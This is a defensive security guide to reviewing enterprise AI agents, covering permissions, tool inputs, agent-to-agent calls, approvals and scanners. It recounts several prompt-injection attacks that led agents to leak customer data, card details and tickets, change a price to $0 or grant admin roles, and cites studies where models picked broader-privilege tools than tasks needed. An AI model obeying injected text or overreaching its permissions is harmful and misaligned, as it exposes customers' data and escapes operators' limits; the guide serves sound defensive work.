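Google Cloud offers a similar control, the principal access boundary, which can confine agents to the resources in one folder even if their other permissions would allow more. Someone other than the agent's maker should control these limits, because a maker who can loosen them will be tempted to do so when the agent fails. AWS also advises using credentials that expire after 15 to 60 minutes, limiting access by region, time and network, and checking every quarter for permissions the agent no longer needs.

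Read and delete permissions should be separate. Most agents read often and rarely need to delete anything, so the main role should have no delete permission. AWS explains that on AgentCore the role's permissions apply to every operation the agent performs. If the invoice agent's role allowed it to delete files, it could do so even when somebody only asked for a payment date.

When a task includes deletion, a separate tool with its own role can carry it out after a person approves. The agent's main role must not be able to switch to the deletion role without that approval, or the separation is useless. The reviewer should also check what "write" allows, because replacing a file's contents destroys the old version as deletion would. Cloud storage services can keep earlier versions and recently deleted files, which makes mistakes easier to undo.

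Reviewers should read rules against deletion carefully. A comment in Google Cloud's example policy for all the agents in an organisation says that it stops them from creating or deleting storage buckets, but the rule itself blocks deleting buckets and creating roles. Agents with the right permission could therefore still create buckets. The rule also doesn't cover the files inside a bucket, because Google has a separate permission for deleting those. An agent might be unable to delete a bucket of invoices but still able to delete every invoice in it. Before release, the reviewer should use the agent's account to try deleting a test bucket and the dummy files in it.

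## Checking what tools and connected agents can do

Permissions limit what an agent can reach, and its tools determine how much of that access the model can use in an ordinary conversation. For example, an invoice agent might be able to read only one folder, but if the model chooses who receives its emails, it can send that folder's contents to anyone. In this step, the reviewer checks the inputs of every tool and then follows every link to another agent.

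### What the maker fixes and what the model fills in

A tool call is a short structured request in which the model names a tool and gives a value for each of its inputs. For example, if an employee tells a support agent that a laptop is broken, the model might name the "send email" tool and give the recipient, subject and text. Other software then attaches the credentials and sends the email.

The maker has already chosen the tools, their credentials and the descriptions that help the model choose a tool. The maker also decides where each tool input comes from. An input can be a fixed value, such as the help desk's address, or come from a source the user can't alter, such as the customer number linked to a verified sign-in. Otherwise, the model fills it in from the conversation and anything else it has read.

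The model is expected to write the text of a message, but the reviewer should look for cases where it also sets inputs that decide where data goes or whose data comes back. The model bases these inputs on all the text it has received, so anyone who can add to that text can influence them. Microsoft advises agent makers not to let the model choose email recipients, external web addresses or the logic of sensitive actions.

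| Tool | The model can usually fill in | The maker should fix or restrict | Harm if the model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email | Subject and text | Recipient | Customer records go to an outside address |
| Look up a record | Which detail the user wants | Whose record it is | One customer sees another's data |
| Change a record | The new date or note | The record and the fields | A customer changes a price |
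| Send a web request | A search term or order number | The web address | Data goes to an unknown server |

In a coded agent, the first line of each function shows the reviewer which inputs the model fills in. The model fills in three inputs for `send_email(to, subject, body)` but only the body for `notify_help_desk(body)`.

Some inputs can't be constant. A sales agent has to write to many customers, so its email tool could take the customer number from the open case, look up the address in the customer database and refuse to send to any other. Microsoft also suggests limiting email to approved domains, but this is weaker because anyone with an address at one of those domains can still receive the data.

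### Email tools, web requests and leftover tools

In a 2025 test, researchers built a replica of a customer-service agent and got it to email customer data to an outsider (discussed in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection*, 2025). The attack would have worked without anyone at the company clicking anything, according to an account published by the Cloud Security Alliance. Microsoft rated the problem critical and fixed it within two months. The researchers' original attack texts then stopped working, and their tests suggested that the fix was mainly a filter for hostile prompts.

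A filter helps, but it doesn't change the settings that made the leak possible. The agent took in text from outsiders, and it could read customer records and email an outside address. New wording might get past the filter, so the maker should still set a fixed recipient for the agent's emails.

Direct web requests need a similar check. Microsoft looks for requests that go to services with an existing connector, lack encryption or use unusual ports (a port is a numbered entry point on a server). If a connector exists, the reviewer should ask the maker to use it, because a direct request bypasses its controls. Otherwise, the maker should set the address in advance and let the model supply only a harmless part, such as an order number. Administrators can also write a data policy that permits direct requests in development and blocks them in production.

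An agent can leak data even if it has no email or web-request tool. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, describes an attack that Zenity Labs demonstrated on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents. An outsider could put hostile text in a public enquiry form, and an agent that later processed the enquiry would look up other customers' names and deal sizes. The data left through links or images in the agent's output, evading Salesforce's safeguard for outbound links. Zenity reported the flaw in June 2026, and Salesforce fixed it on 18 August.

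Only Salesforce could repair the safeguard, but its customers can limit what the agent can look up. Zenity noted that the agent's "Query Records" tool could typically reach accounts, contacts and more. An agent that sorts new enquiries needs to read them, and perhaps a list of sales regions, but not the value of every open deal.

Tools that are no longer needed are easy to miss because the agent works well with them in place. Microsoft finds that MCP tools become a risk when a product activates them by default, when makers copy them from one agent to another, or when they stay active after an integration ends. The earlier access check covers MCP servers that let anyone connect. In this check, the reviewer lists every function each server offers the agent and identifies which ones the task needs.

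Shortcuts for makers can also give an agent tools it doesn't need. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio* lists a preview feature from November 2025 that adds a set of Outlook or SharePoint tools in one step. Microsoft reasonably presents it as a way to reduce set-up errors, but a maker who needs one tool from the set may end up with several. The reviewer should check whether the agent needs each tool in the set.

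A tool can also gain functions after approval. Xcelcor's *Copilot can now edit and delete data in your other apps* (2026) reports such a change in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a ready-made assistant. Some of its connectors to outside services could previously only read data, but they can now create, change and delete it, according to Microsoft's release notes of 1 December 2026. Administrators can turn the connectors off.

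### Why instructions don't enforce a limit

An agent with generative orchestration and no instructions has little to go on besides its tool descriptions and the conversation. Microsoft warns that such an agent may drift from its purpose, take unplanned actions and be easier to manipulate. The maker should add instructions, including when to hand over to a person.

Good instructions make mistakes less likely, but they can't stop a tool call that contradicts them. The reviewer should mark every "never" and "only" in the instructions and find the setting that enforces each one. "Only email the help desk" needs an email tool with a fixed recipient, and "Never change a price" needs a tool that can't write to the price field. If the setting is missing, the maker should add it or the approvers should record the gap as a risk they accept. Some rules, such as "never give legal advice", have no matching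 setting, so the reviewer has to leave them for the behaviour tests.

### Tenable's travel agent

The security company Tenable tested an agent that relied on instructions in this way. For *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (December 2025), its researchers built a travel agent in Copilot Studio that booked trips, sent summaries and changed reservations without human help. The reservations were in a SharePoint file with invented customers and credit card numbers. The researchers gave the agent restrictive instructions, and it at first refused to list its tools, but it listed them after the researchers reworded the request.

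They then asked for reservations 23 to 25 and received the card details of all three customers. In another test, they used a prompt injection to get the agent to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0.

Tenable had tried to prevent the first result by giving the agent a SharePoint action called "get item", which fetches one record, instead of "get items", which fetches several. But nothing limited how often the model could call the action, so the model called it once for each number.

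Even a single call could have exposed a stranger's booking, because the tool accepted any reservation number without checking whose it was.

| Result | What the tool allowed | What the task needed | Narrower setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent showed other customers' bookings | Reading any reservation by number | Reading the customer's own reservations | Take the customer number from the sign-in |
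| The bookings included card details | Reading every field | Dates, destination and price | Keep card details in a separate store |
| The price fell to $0 | Changing every field | Changing dates and the number of guests | Allow changes to those fields only |

Tenable recommends limiting write access to specific fields, even if the company has to split its data to do so. That can be a lot of work for a maker who chose a shared SharePoint file for convenience, but better instructions wouldn't have fixed any of the three faults.

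Tenable tested only one agent, which it built itself, so the test shows how the fault works but not how many real agents have it. The company also sells a product for securing AI. It doesn't report a reply from Microsoft. The SharePoint actions worked as designed, so anyone who built an agent with the same set-up would have to correct it themselves.

### When a model picks a broader tool than it needs

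A model may choose an unnecessarily powerful tool even if nobody is attacking it. Two groups of researchers measured this in simulations in 2026.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 tasks in areas such as databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. Each task came with six tools, three with narrow access and three with broader access. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each of the six could complete the task. The researchers made the narrow tools fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and recorded what the model tried next, for up to five turns.

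In more than 30% of tasks, six of the eleven models used a broader tool without first trying a narrower one. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

The temporary errors made overreach much more common. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broader tool in five tasks, but used one after trying one narrow tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35. The scoring is strict, since a person might also use an administrator's tool after two failures, but a lost connection doesn't justify using wider access.

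The researchers found that telling models to prefer narrow tools and retry before switching reduced their use of broader ones, but less so once the narrow tools had failed. Training designed for the purpose worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%. General safety training didn't reliably help. It cut another model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but that model's use of broader tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. So a reviewer can't assume that a model with good safety scores will choose its tools carefully.

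Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FORTIS*, found higher rates. They tested ten models on email, online-shop and file tasks using *skills*, which are written guides to a type of task, its limits and its usual tools. In the first part, each model had to pick the narrowest suitable skill out of 20 for each of 600 requests. In the second, it received the full text of one skill for each of 1,543 requests and had to choose from at least 56 tools.

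The models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of requests in the first part and 45.2% to 66.6% in the second. These figures include requests for which the model gave no usable answer. In the second part, the models chose too much on 43.8% to 61.2% of requests.

Failure rates rose most when a broader tool was more convenient because it needed fewer details than the narrow ones. The models then failed on 75.0% to 97.8% of requests. They failed on 71.1% to 96.0% when a request came close to the skill's stated limit. Even on straightforward requests, the failure rate ranged from 4.5% for Gemini 3 Flash to 50.9% for GPT-5.5.

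Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a rate below 10% in one and 56.0% in the second part of the other. The rates probably differ because Li and colleagues offered about ten times as many tools and counted any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as overreach, so one harmless extra tool was enough to fail. Neither figure predicts how often a particular company's agent will do this. Both studies tested models that now have successors, although Li and colleagues found no consistent improvement from smaller to larger models in the same family.

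The models in the second part were given the skill's limits and still exceeded them. Li and colleagues conclude that software outside the model has to enforce such limits when the agent calls a tool.

The results also suggest that the maker should remove a broader tool if a narrow one is enough for the task, since the model can't choose a tool the agent doesn't have. The narrow tool should also be reliable and easy to call, because errors and missing details make models more likely to choose broader ones. If the narrow tool fails repeatedly, the agent should stop and report the error.

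### ServiceNow's discoverable agents

An agent that can call other agents can also use their tools. A reviewer who checks each agent separately may approve one that reads tickets and another that changes records without noticing that the first can call the second.

AppOmni, a company that sells security for cloud software, found that this could happen by default in Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI product. Three default settings made it possible:

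- **The model supports discovery.** Both models that customers could select as the default, ServiceNow's own and one from Azure OpenAI, let an agent look for others to help with a task.
- **ServiceNow groups agents automatically.** Agents on the same chat channel join one team, and members of a team can call each other.
- **Published agents are discoverable.** ServiceNow marks an agent as available to its team when its maker publishes it.

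Aaron Costello, AppOmni's head of research at the time, tested these defaults with two ready-made agents that only an administrator could use. One read and categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. Costello also created a user account with few rights, which could submit tickets but not read anyone else's.

In one of Costello's tests of ServiceNow, a user submitted a ticket with a prompt injection in its description. When an administrator asked one agent to categorise the ticket, that agent brought in a second agent, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the user's ticket, where the user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to send data out by email.

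By default, the agents ran with the credentials of the end user who started the conversation. This didn't stop the attack, because the attacker only had to wait for someone with enough rights to start one, in this case the administrator. The sharing list didn't help either, since the attacker never opened a chat with an agent.

ServiceNow confirmed to AppOmni that the behaviour was intended. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the company updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly, and TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* adds that it didn't plan any other changes. Customers therefore have to change the discovery defaults themselves. According to CyberScoop, ServiceNow did issue patches for a separate vulnerability in its AI agent software, also linked to AppOmni's research, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited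 it.

ServiceNow's position is defensible, because the ability to find other agents is a selling point and customers can restrict it. But someone who publishes a ticket-sorting agent has no obvious reason to check which team it belongs to, and Costello found that even administrators often don't know about the software that passes tasks between agents.

AppOmni recommends splitting agents into separate teams, each with only the agents needed for one task. In a team of ten, each agent can call nine others, which makes 90 possible calls. Splitting the same agents into five teams of two reduces that to ten. But which agents are paired matters more than the number of possible calls, because the attack still works if the agent that reads tickets and the agent that changes records are in the same team.

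### Connected Agents in Copilot Studio

Microsoft announced a similar feature for Copilot Studio in 2025. It lets makers reuse an existing agent, such as one that sends official emails, instead of building the same functions again. Zenity Labs' *Connected Agents* reports that the option was on by default for new agents and made an agent's knowledge, tools and topics available to other agents in the same environment.

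Zenity found that Copilot Studio gave owners no way to see which agents had connected to theirs. When one agent called another, the call appeared only in the calling agent's activity tab.

To show the risk, Zenity built a customer-support agent that sent email from the company's support address using its owner's credentials. A second agent, standing in for one built by a disgruntled employee, connected to it and sent emails that appeared to come from the company. If the attacker had also published the second agent without requiring sign-in, anyone on the internet could have sent email from the support address. In *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors*, Underhill (2025) calls the issue more than theoretical because the demonstration worked, but mentions no real victims. Zenity sells a product that displays these connections.

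Neither Zenity nor Underhill reports a reply from Microsoft, but Microsoft has since changed its documentation. In February 2026, the documentation listed three conditions for a connection: the agent being called had to be in the same environment, published and open to other agents. The April version of *Connect to an existing Copilot Studio agent* adds that the maker of the calling agent must own the other agent or have it shared with them. It isn't clear whether Microsoft changed the product or only described it more fully, since Zenity had already written that people with editing rights could make the connection.

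In April, any agent could still connect to another in its environment by default unless the second agent's maker turned this off, so the ownership condition offers little protection to an agent that its maker has shared widely.

The maker should turn off the setting "Let other agents connect to and use this one" unless another agent needs the connection. If one does, the calling agent's maker can clear the box that passes on the conversation history, so that the connected agent receives only its task. Zenity recommends treating every agent with this setting on as if anonymous strangers could use it. That is too strict for an agent in a closed environment with a few trusted makers, but sensible for one with stored credentials or confidential knowledge.

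### Which actions need a person's approval

After removing unused tools and fixing sensitive inputs, the reviewer decides which of the remaining tools need supervised mode. AppOmni recommends it for tools that read or change records or send email. If people must approve every lookup, they will soon approve requests without reading them, so a reasonable compromise is to supervise writing, deleting and sending, and to use permissions to limit what the agent can read. An agent that handles very sensitive records may need approval to read them too.

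An approval request has to show the exact action. In Costello's test, an administrator who had asked for a ticket to be categorised would have seen that the agent was about to paste another ticket's contents into it, and would have had good reason to refuse. The administrator would probably have approved a request that said only "The agent wants to update a record".

The approver must also be someone who would object to a harmful action. In Tenable's free trip example, the customer in the chat wanted the price to be $0 and would have approved the change. User approval protects against hostile text from other people, but a public agent needs a member of staff to approve refunds or price changes. Agents that run with no user present also need staff approval for such actions. Copilot Studio has a preview feature that pauses an automated flow, asks named reviewers for information by Outlook and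 continues with their answers. Makers could use it to ask for approval.

Other settings can cancel supervised mode. ServiceNow has a system property, `sn_aia.enable_usecase_tool_execution_mode_override`, that is off by default. If an administrator turns it on, any agent with at least one unsupervised tool runs all its tools without approval, even those whose own settings require it. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Xcelcor, the new connector functions request approval before each change, but a user can select "Always allow" for a tool to stop the requests.

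The reviewer should try each tool that requires approval on a dummy record. Nothing should change before the approver agrees or after the approver refuses. This test confirms only that the approval step works. Repeated tests with hostile text come later in the review.

### Drawing which agent can call which

The last check needs a diagram of all the agents in the environment, with an arrow from each agent to every agent it can call. In Copilot Studio, each calling agent's Agents page shows which agents it can call. A reviewer who looks only at the agent under review would miss incoming calls because of the gaps Zenity found.

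The diagram should include callers that are easy to overlook, such as automated flows and any agents on other platforms. Microsoft added a way for automated flows to call agents in March 2026, and in April it made a general protocol for connecting agents to each other fully available in Copilot Studio. The diagram should also show shared storage, such as the agent memory that AWS's default roles left open, because one agent can leave text there for another to read.

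The reviewer then adds up the permissions along the arrows. Suppose a company has these four agents:

| Agent | Who can use it directly | What its own tools do | Which agent it can call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday agent | All staff | Read holiday balances | Ticket agent |
| Ticket agent | IT staff | Read support tickets | Records agent |
| Records agent | Two administrators | Read and change staff records | Mail agent |
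| Mail agent | Nobody | Send email to any address | None |

The holiday agent can use the other three agents to read tickets, change staff records and send email to anyone, even though it looks harmless on its own.

Whether an ordinary employee can use this depends on the credentials at each step, so the reviewer should write the credential type next to each arrow. Even end-user credentials protect the staff records only if the platform passes the employee's identity from one agent to the next.

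One change often removes most of the risk. If the ticket agent doesn't need to change staff records, its maker can delete the arrow to the records agent, which leaves the holiday agent with balances and tickets. The company should then ask why the holiday agent needs tickets at all. If the ticket agent does need to change staff records, connecting it to a separate agent that can change only the one field the task requires would be safer than connecting it to the full records agent.

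## What automated checks catch and miss

Automated checks can do part of a reviewer's work by warning an agent's maker about a risky setting, blocking the setting, or searching for it across all the company's agents. A maker can ignore a warning but can't get past a block. A search changes nothing until someone reads the results and contacts the agent's owner.

| Check in Copilot Studio | Type | Who has to switch it on | What happens |
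|---|---|---|---|
| Scan before publication | Warning | Nobody, because it runs automatically | The maker sees the risk and can still publish |
| Data policy | Block | An administrator, who also has to write the policy | The maker can't publish an agent that breaks it |
| Block on maker credentials | Block | An administrator | Every tool needs the end user's sign-in |
| Hunting query | Search | An administrator, after the company buys a licence | The security team gets a list of agents to check |

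### The scan before publication

Copilot Studio scans each agent before its maker publishes it. Microsoft documents three triggers for a warning: the maker has selected "No authentication", switched a connector or flow to maker credentials, or shared the agent with everyone in the organisation.

These match broad sharing (item 1), missing sign-in (item 2) and maker credentials (item 6) on Microsoft's February list of ten misconfigurations. Microsoft (2026) lists no scan warning among the controls for the other seven. An agent could therefore have no instructions, a database password in one of its topics and an email tool with an open recipient field, and its maker might see no warning.

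Even the three triggers seem narrower than the items they match. Item 1 includes sharing with broad groups, but the documented trigger is sharing with everyone, so a maker who shares an agent with a security group of 5,000 people may not get a warning. Item 2 includes agents that require sign-in only when a topic needs it, but the documented trigger is only "No authentication". The scan may check for more than Microsoft documents, so a reviewer who wants to rely on it should try both cases on a test agent.

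The reviewer should also ask the maker which warnings appeared and why they published the agent anyway. Makers who learned from Microsoft's own exercise may not remember seeing a warning, because the exercise tells them to ignore the one about sign-in.

### Settings that an administrator can block

A data policy can prevent many of the faults that the scan doesn't report. According to Microsoft, an administrator can use one to require sign-in or block direct web requests, event triggers, particular channels, types of knowledge source and individual connectors. Blocking a connector also blocks any MCP server that depends on it. If an agent violates a policy, the Publish button stops working and the maker can download a file that lists each violation.

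Data policies can also stop an agent from combining connectors. The administrator sorts connectors into groups, and an agent can't share data between connectors in different groups. If the customer database is in one group and email is in another, no agent covered by the policy can use both. This removes a common route for leaks, but it also blocks a legitimate agent that emails customers about their orders.

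Administrators can allow or deny specific addresses for web requests, SharePoint and public websites. Microsoft's guide describes no such filter for email recipients. An administrator can switch off the action that sends email, but the reviewer still has to check the recipient of every email tool that remains.

Since early 2025, Microsoft has enforced data policies for all customers and no longer exempts any agents. This helps a company only if its administrators have written suitable policies. Enforcement happens in real time, and both users and makers see the error messages, so an administrator should find out which live agents a new policy will affect. Blocking event triggers also stops automated evaluations that use a signed-in account, which a company can run in a separate test environment instead.

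The Power Platform admin centre also has a separate sign-in setting. According to a Microsoft notice reprinted by itelio, an agent blocks anonymous access if either this setting or a data policy blocks it. A reviewer who finds that one of them allows anonymous access therefore has to check the other.

The block on maker credentials is more drastic than a data policy. Microsoft warns that it immediately switches every tool of every agent in the environment, including live agents, to end-user credentials. It also stops the use of stored API keys, and agents that run without a user fail. Because the block applies to a whole environment or group of environments, a company can turn it on for its chat agents and keep its scheduled agents in a separate environment without it. That separate environment needs closer manual checks.

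Microsoft has repeatedly delayed the release of this block. It announced general availability for 19 September 2025, according to Handsontek's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication*, then for 30 October 2025, according to itelio, and then for 25 August 2026, in a notice reprinted by itelio. In July 2026, Microsoft's roadmap entry, *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2026), still listed the block as in development, with a preview dating from September 2025. Microsoft's documentation already explains how to use the block, so an administrator can look for "Control maker credential options" among an environment's features and test whether it works.

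Safe-sharing enforcement, due in preview on 24 July 2026, is less disruptive because makers can still build with their own credentials. It is meant to stop them from sharing an agent or flow that relies on those credentials, or on system credentials not intended for reuse. The notice reprinted by itelio says that the check applies when makers design, publish and share, and that administrators don't need to do anything, but it doesn't make clear whether enforcement is on by default. Microsoft's roadmap entry, *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026), listed the feature as in development in July, so administrators should test that it blocks such an agent before relying on it.

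BeyondTrust's Simon Maxwell-Stewart argues that companies lack the controls that would contain a misused agent because "they are all opt-in". In TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, he says many companies have no policy separating connectors, leave environments unmanaged and don't consistently record access to data. He gives no figures, and BeyondTrust sells identity-security products. He also repeats the disputed claim that Copilot Studio selects maker credentials by default.

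The criticism is largely right about the blocks, because an administrator has to write a data policy and turn on the block on maker credentials. Microsoft's answer, in effect, is that agents are secure by default and makers get a warning when they change the three documented settings. That is a fair defence for sign-in and sharing, but not for an open recipient field or a pasted key, which have no secure default and no documented warning.

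### Searching with Microsoft's queries

Microsoft provides queries that search an inventory of agents for the ten misconfigurations. They are on the advanced hunting page of the Defender portal, under Queries > AI Agents. The originals are in Microsoft's Azure-Sentinel repository on GitHub, where an index entry for one of the *Copilot Studio AI Agents* queries lists its folder as Hunting Queries > AI Agents > Copilot Studio Connector.

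Since 1 July 2026, the inventory and queries have required an Agent 365 licence, according to Microsoft. Separate licences for Defender for Cloud Apps and Copilot Studio, which an older Microsoft guide accepts, are no longer enough. An administrator also has to make sure that the "Security for AI Agents" switch in Defender is on. Existing Agent 365 rules that blocked harmful actions in running agents stopped blocking them on the same date, until someone defined the rules again, so a company may wrongly believe that its rules still block these actions.

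Saved queries also need checking. Microsoft has replaced the table they search, `AIAgentsInfo`, with a new one. Its transition guide calls the new table `AgentInfo`, but the working example in its inventory guide uses `AgentsInfo`. Some column names in that example have also changed, so updating the table name in an old query may not be enough. If a query returns no agents, either it found no faults or it no longer works. The quickest way to tell is to run it on a test agent with a known fault.

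Many of the queries cover drafts as well as published agents, so a reviewer can run them before release. Each query searches for a precise pattern, and reading its code shows what it would miss. Microsoft's published query for hard-coded credentials looks for ten formats, including the keys of several large services and web addresses that contain a password. It will usually miss an ordinary password, which has no recognisable format. It also searches tools and topics but not the agent's instructions, where makers also paste keys.

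Microsoft's query for direct web requests that should use a connector checks for only two addresses, both for Microsoft services. It would miss a direct request to Salesforce, even though Salesforce has a connector. The query for missing sign-in finds agents with sign-in set to "None" but misses those that ask for sign-in only when needed. The old table recorded that setting in a separate column, `AuthenticationTrigger`, so the security team could write its own query for it.

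### How the email query works

The query for emails with AI-controlled inputs is meant to find the open recipient field, one of the more dangerous faults on Microsoft's list. These are its main steps in the version that *Copilot Studio AI Agents* reproduces:

| Line of the query | Effect |
|---|---|
| `summarize arg_max(Timestamp, *) by AIAgentId` | Takes the latest record of each agent |
| `where AgentStatus != "Deleted"` | Removes deleted agents |
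| `where IsGenerativeOrchestrationEnabled` | Keeps agents whose model selects the tools |
| `mvexpand Action = AgentToolsDetails` | Puts each tool on its own row |
| `where OperationId == "SendEmailV2"` | Keeps tools that send email through Outlook |
| `where isempty(Action.inputs)` | Keeps tools with no inputs recorded in their settings |

According to a comment in Microsoft's own copy, the empty list in the last line means that the model fills in every input. The query therefore flags an email tool only if its maker has preset none of its inputs.

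If the maker fixes the subject line as "Help-desk request" but leaves the recipient to the model, the list of inputs has one entry. The query looks for an empty list, so it will probably skip the tool, even though the agent can still email anyone.

Microsoft's companion query for external mailboxes probably wouldn't find this agent either. The code in *Copilot Studio AI Agents* reads the fixed address in a tool's "To" input and compares its domain with the company's own. If the model chooses the recipient, there is no fixed address to compare.

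This conclusion is an inference from the code, not the result of a test. It assumes that Copilot Studio stores a fixed subject in the same list that the query examines, which is how the companion query treats a fixed recipient. On that assumption, the two queries would give these results for tools added directly to an agent:

| Email tool | AI-controlled inputs query | External mailboxes query | Is the recipient open? |
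|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook, nothing fixed | Flags it | Misses it | Yes |
| Outlook, only the subject fixed | Misses it | Misses it | Yes |
| Outlook, recipient fixed to an outside address | Doesn't flag it | Flags it | No |
| Outlook, recipient fixed to the help desk | Doesn't flag it | Doesn't flag it | No |
| Shared mailbox, nothing fixed | Misses it | Misses it | Yes |

The shared mailbox escapes for a simpler reason. Its operation has a different name, `SharedMailboxSendEmailV2`, which the first query doesn't look for.

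A reviewer can test this by building an agent with a fixed subject and an open recipient and running both queries. If neither flags it, the security team could write a query that lists every email tool without a fixed "To" address, whatever its other inputs. The results would also include sales agents that legitimately email many customers, so someone would have to check how each tool limits its recipients.

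### Scanners for secrets in code

For a coded agent, a secret scanner searches the source code and its history for passwords and keys. Developers usually have to add the scanner to the repository or the build process. Recent tests show that small details of the code can affect what the scanner finds.

*Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) changed only the character immediately after a credential. Of 16 characters common in real source code, eight caused Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, to miss the credential. The scanner could therefore find a key in one file but miss it in another where different punctuation follows it.

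Results for TruffleHog, another scanner, depended more on what else was in the file. It detected 66.7% of credentials that were alone in a file, 83.3% when each credential had its companion secret beside it, and 100% when a file contained several credentials. The most useful guide is the realistic settings file with comments and unrelated options, where it detected 82.8%. Much of the difference came from credentials that belong in pairs, such as AWS credentials. TruffleHog found none of these in isolation and all of them when a secret access key was present. The study does not rank the scanners because its single-credential files put TruffleHog at a disadvantage.

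*Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested scanners on 194 real credentials from code that 113 business web applications send to visitors' browsers. SecretSifter, the study's main scanner, found 151 (78%). The language model Claude Opus found 166 (86%), and eight other scanners found fewer than either. A language model helped compile the list of credentials, which may have favoured Claude Opus. The sample contains only browser code, so the results apply best to code such as a custom chat page, where a developer might leave the secret that connects the page to the agent.

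Neither study supports treating a clean scan as proof that the code contains no keys. Running two scanners that work differently takes little effort, and the reviewer can also ask the maker how the agent signs in to each system. If the maker can't point to a secret store or a managed identity, there is probably a key somewhere.

### Policy analysers and deployment-file checks

A cloud policy analyser reads the permissions of an agent's role and reports problems such as wildcards or access from outside the company. A deployment-file check compares the file that sets up the agent with a list of rules, such as "no service may accept anonymous callers". Someone on the cloud or development team has to set up both tools and decide whether a failed check stops the release.

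Checking the configuration file and analysing the live role find different faults. If an engineer adds a permission by hand after deployment, it won't be in the file, but an analyser that reads the live role can report it. The file check can run before the agent exists, but it can miss a fault caused by something the file leaves out. For example, the AWS toolkit puts an agent on a public network if the file has no network setting, so the rule has to require a private network instead of searching for the word "public".

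Neither tool takes the agent's task into account. An analyser should flag a role that can read every storage bucket. But if the role covers only two folders, invoices and payroll, the policy looks properly restricted, and only someone who has read the agent's record will notice that an invoice agent doesn't need payroll. Reviewers can test their own tools by adding a few known faults to a copy of the agent's files and counting how many the tools report.

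AWS warns more broadly that scanners which match known patterns miss flaws that depend on context. A rule that looks for missing input checks won't detect that a prompt injection can change a tool's input, and a rule that examines one agent's code won't detect that a chain of agents gives a caller too much access. In Tenable's travel agent, for example, each call to the lookup tool was valid, and the flaw was that the customer could ask for someone else's booking.

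AWS's remedy is AI-based scanning, such as its own product, but its advice gives no error rates. Claude Opus's success at finding secrets is some evidence that language models can find things pattern-matching misses, but finding a key is easier than judging whether an agent should be able to read a given piece of data. A model also can't judge that without being told what the agent is for, so the scanner should receive the agent's record along with its code.

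### Scanners for MCP servers

MCP scanners inspect the servers that supply an agent's tools, and some read configuration files. Apicella (2025), in *Beyond Automation*, describes an experimental scanner of this kind from the security company Snyk, and a method for predicting possible attacks from an agent's configuration and data from its live use. The article gives no error rates.

*VIPER-MCP* (2026) measured two other scanners on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had found to be free of such flaws:

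| Scanner | Flawed servers it missed | Sound servers it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's MCP scanner | 95 of 130 (73.1%) | 32 of 130 (24.6%) |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 83 of 130 (63.8%) | 56 of 130 (43.1%) |

The language model in Cisco's scanner judged tools mainly by their descriptions. It wrongly flagged tools that were powerful for good reasons and missed faults in the code of tools with harmless descriptions. This qualifies AWS's advice, since an AI-based scanner can only find faults in the material it reads.

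False alarms become a bigger problem when few servers have flaws. Suppose a company uses 100 MCP servers and ten of them are flawed. At the measured rates, Cisco's scanner would flag about 25 servers, but only three of those would be flawed. It would miss the other seven flawed servers.

The researchers compared these scanners with their own, which missed ten flawed servers and raised no false alarms. Their scanner had originally discovered 67 of the 130 flawed servers, so the test favoured it. The study measured flaws in code, such as a tool that lets a caller run commands, rather than bad settings. A scanner that does badly on this test might still be good at finding a server that doesn't require sign-in.

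Malicious servers are another problem. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) explains that such a server can hide one malicious tool among several useful ones, and that the tool's description need not reveal the harmful code. A scanner that reads only descriptions could therefore miss it. A malicious server installed on a user's computer can also do damage as soon as it starts, so if a scan starts the server, the reviewer should run the scan on an isolated machine with no real credentials.

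Risky combinations of tools are harder to find than a single bad tool. SCAN-MCP, the scanner in *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), looks for combinations within one server. It excludes chains across servers because data can pass between them in too many ways. If an agent reads customer records through one server and sends email through another, the scanner won't connect the two, so the reviewer still needs a diagram of tools and agents. Even within one server, it can be unclear who is responsible for a fault. One project classified the researchers' report of a cross-tool fault as out of scope, then fixed it about two weeks later.

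Scan results also go out of date. *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet and measured 41.6% turnover in three days. Servers a company runs for itself may change less often, but an MCP scan from the start of a month-long review is weak evidence on release day. The team should repeat the scan just before release and whenever a server changes.

### Which check covers which misconfiguration

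The first ten rows follow Microsoft's list, and the last three add faults from the earlier checks of permissions, tools and connected agents. The column for coded agents is an interpretation, because Microsoft's list covers only Copilot Studio. "None" means the documentation discussed here describes no such check.

| Misconfiguration | Warning before publication | Block | Microsoft query | Check for a coded agent |
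|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sharing too broadly | Yes, for sharing with everyone | Limits on sharing | Yes, for organisation-wide sharing | Deployment-file check, in part |
| 2. No sign-in | Yes | Data policy or sign-in setting | Yes, but not for sign-in on demand | Deployment-file check |
| 3. Risky web requests | None | Data policy | Yes, for certain addresses, ports and unencrypted requests | Code scanner, in part |
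| 4. Email tool with an open recipient | None | Data policy, by removing the email tool | In part | Code review by a person |
| 5. Dormant agents and connections | None | None, though administrators can quarantine agents | Yes | Cloud usage records |
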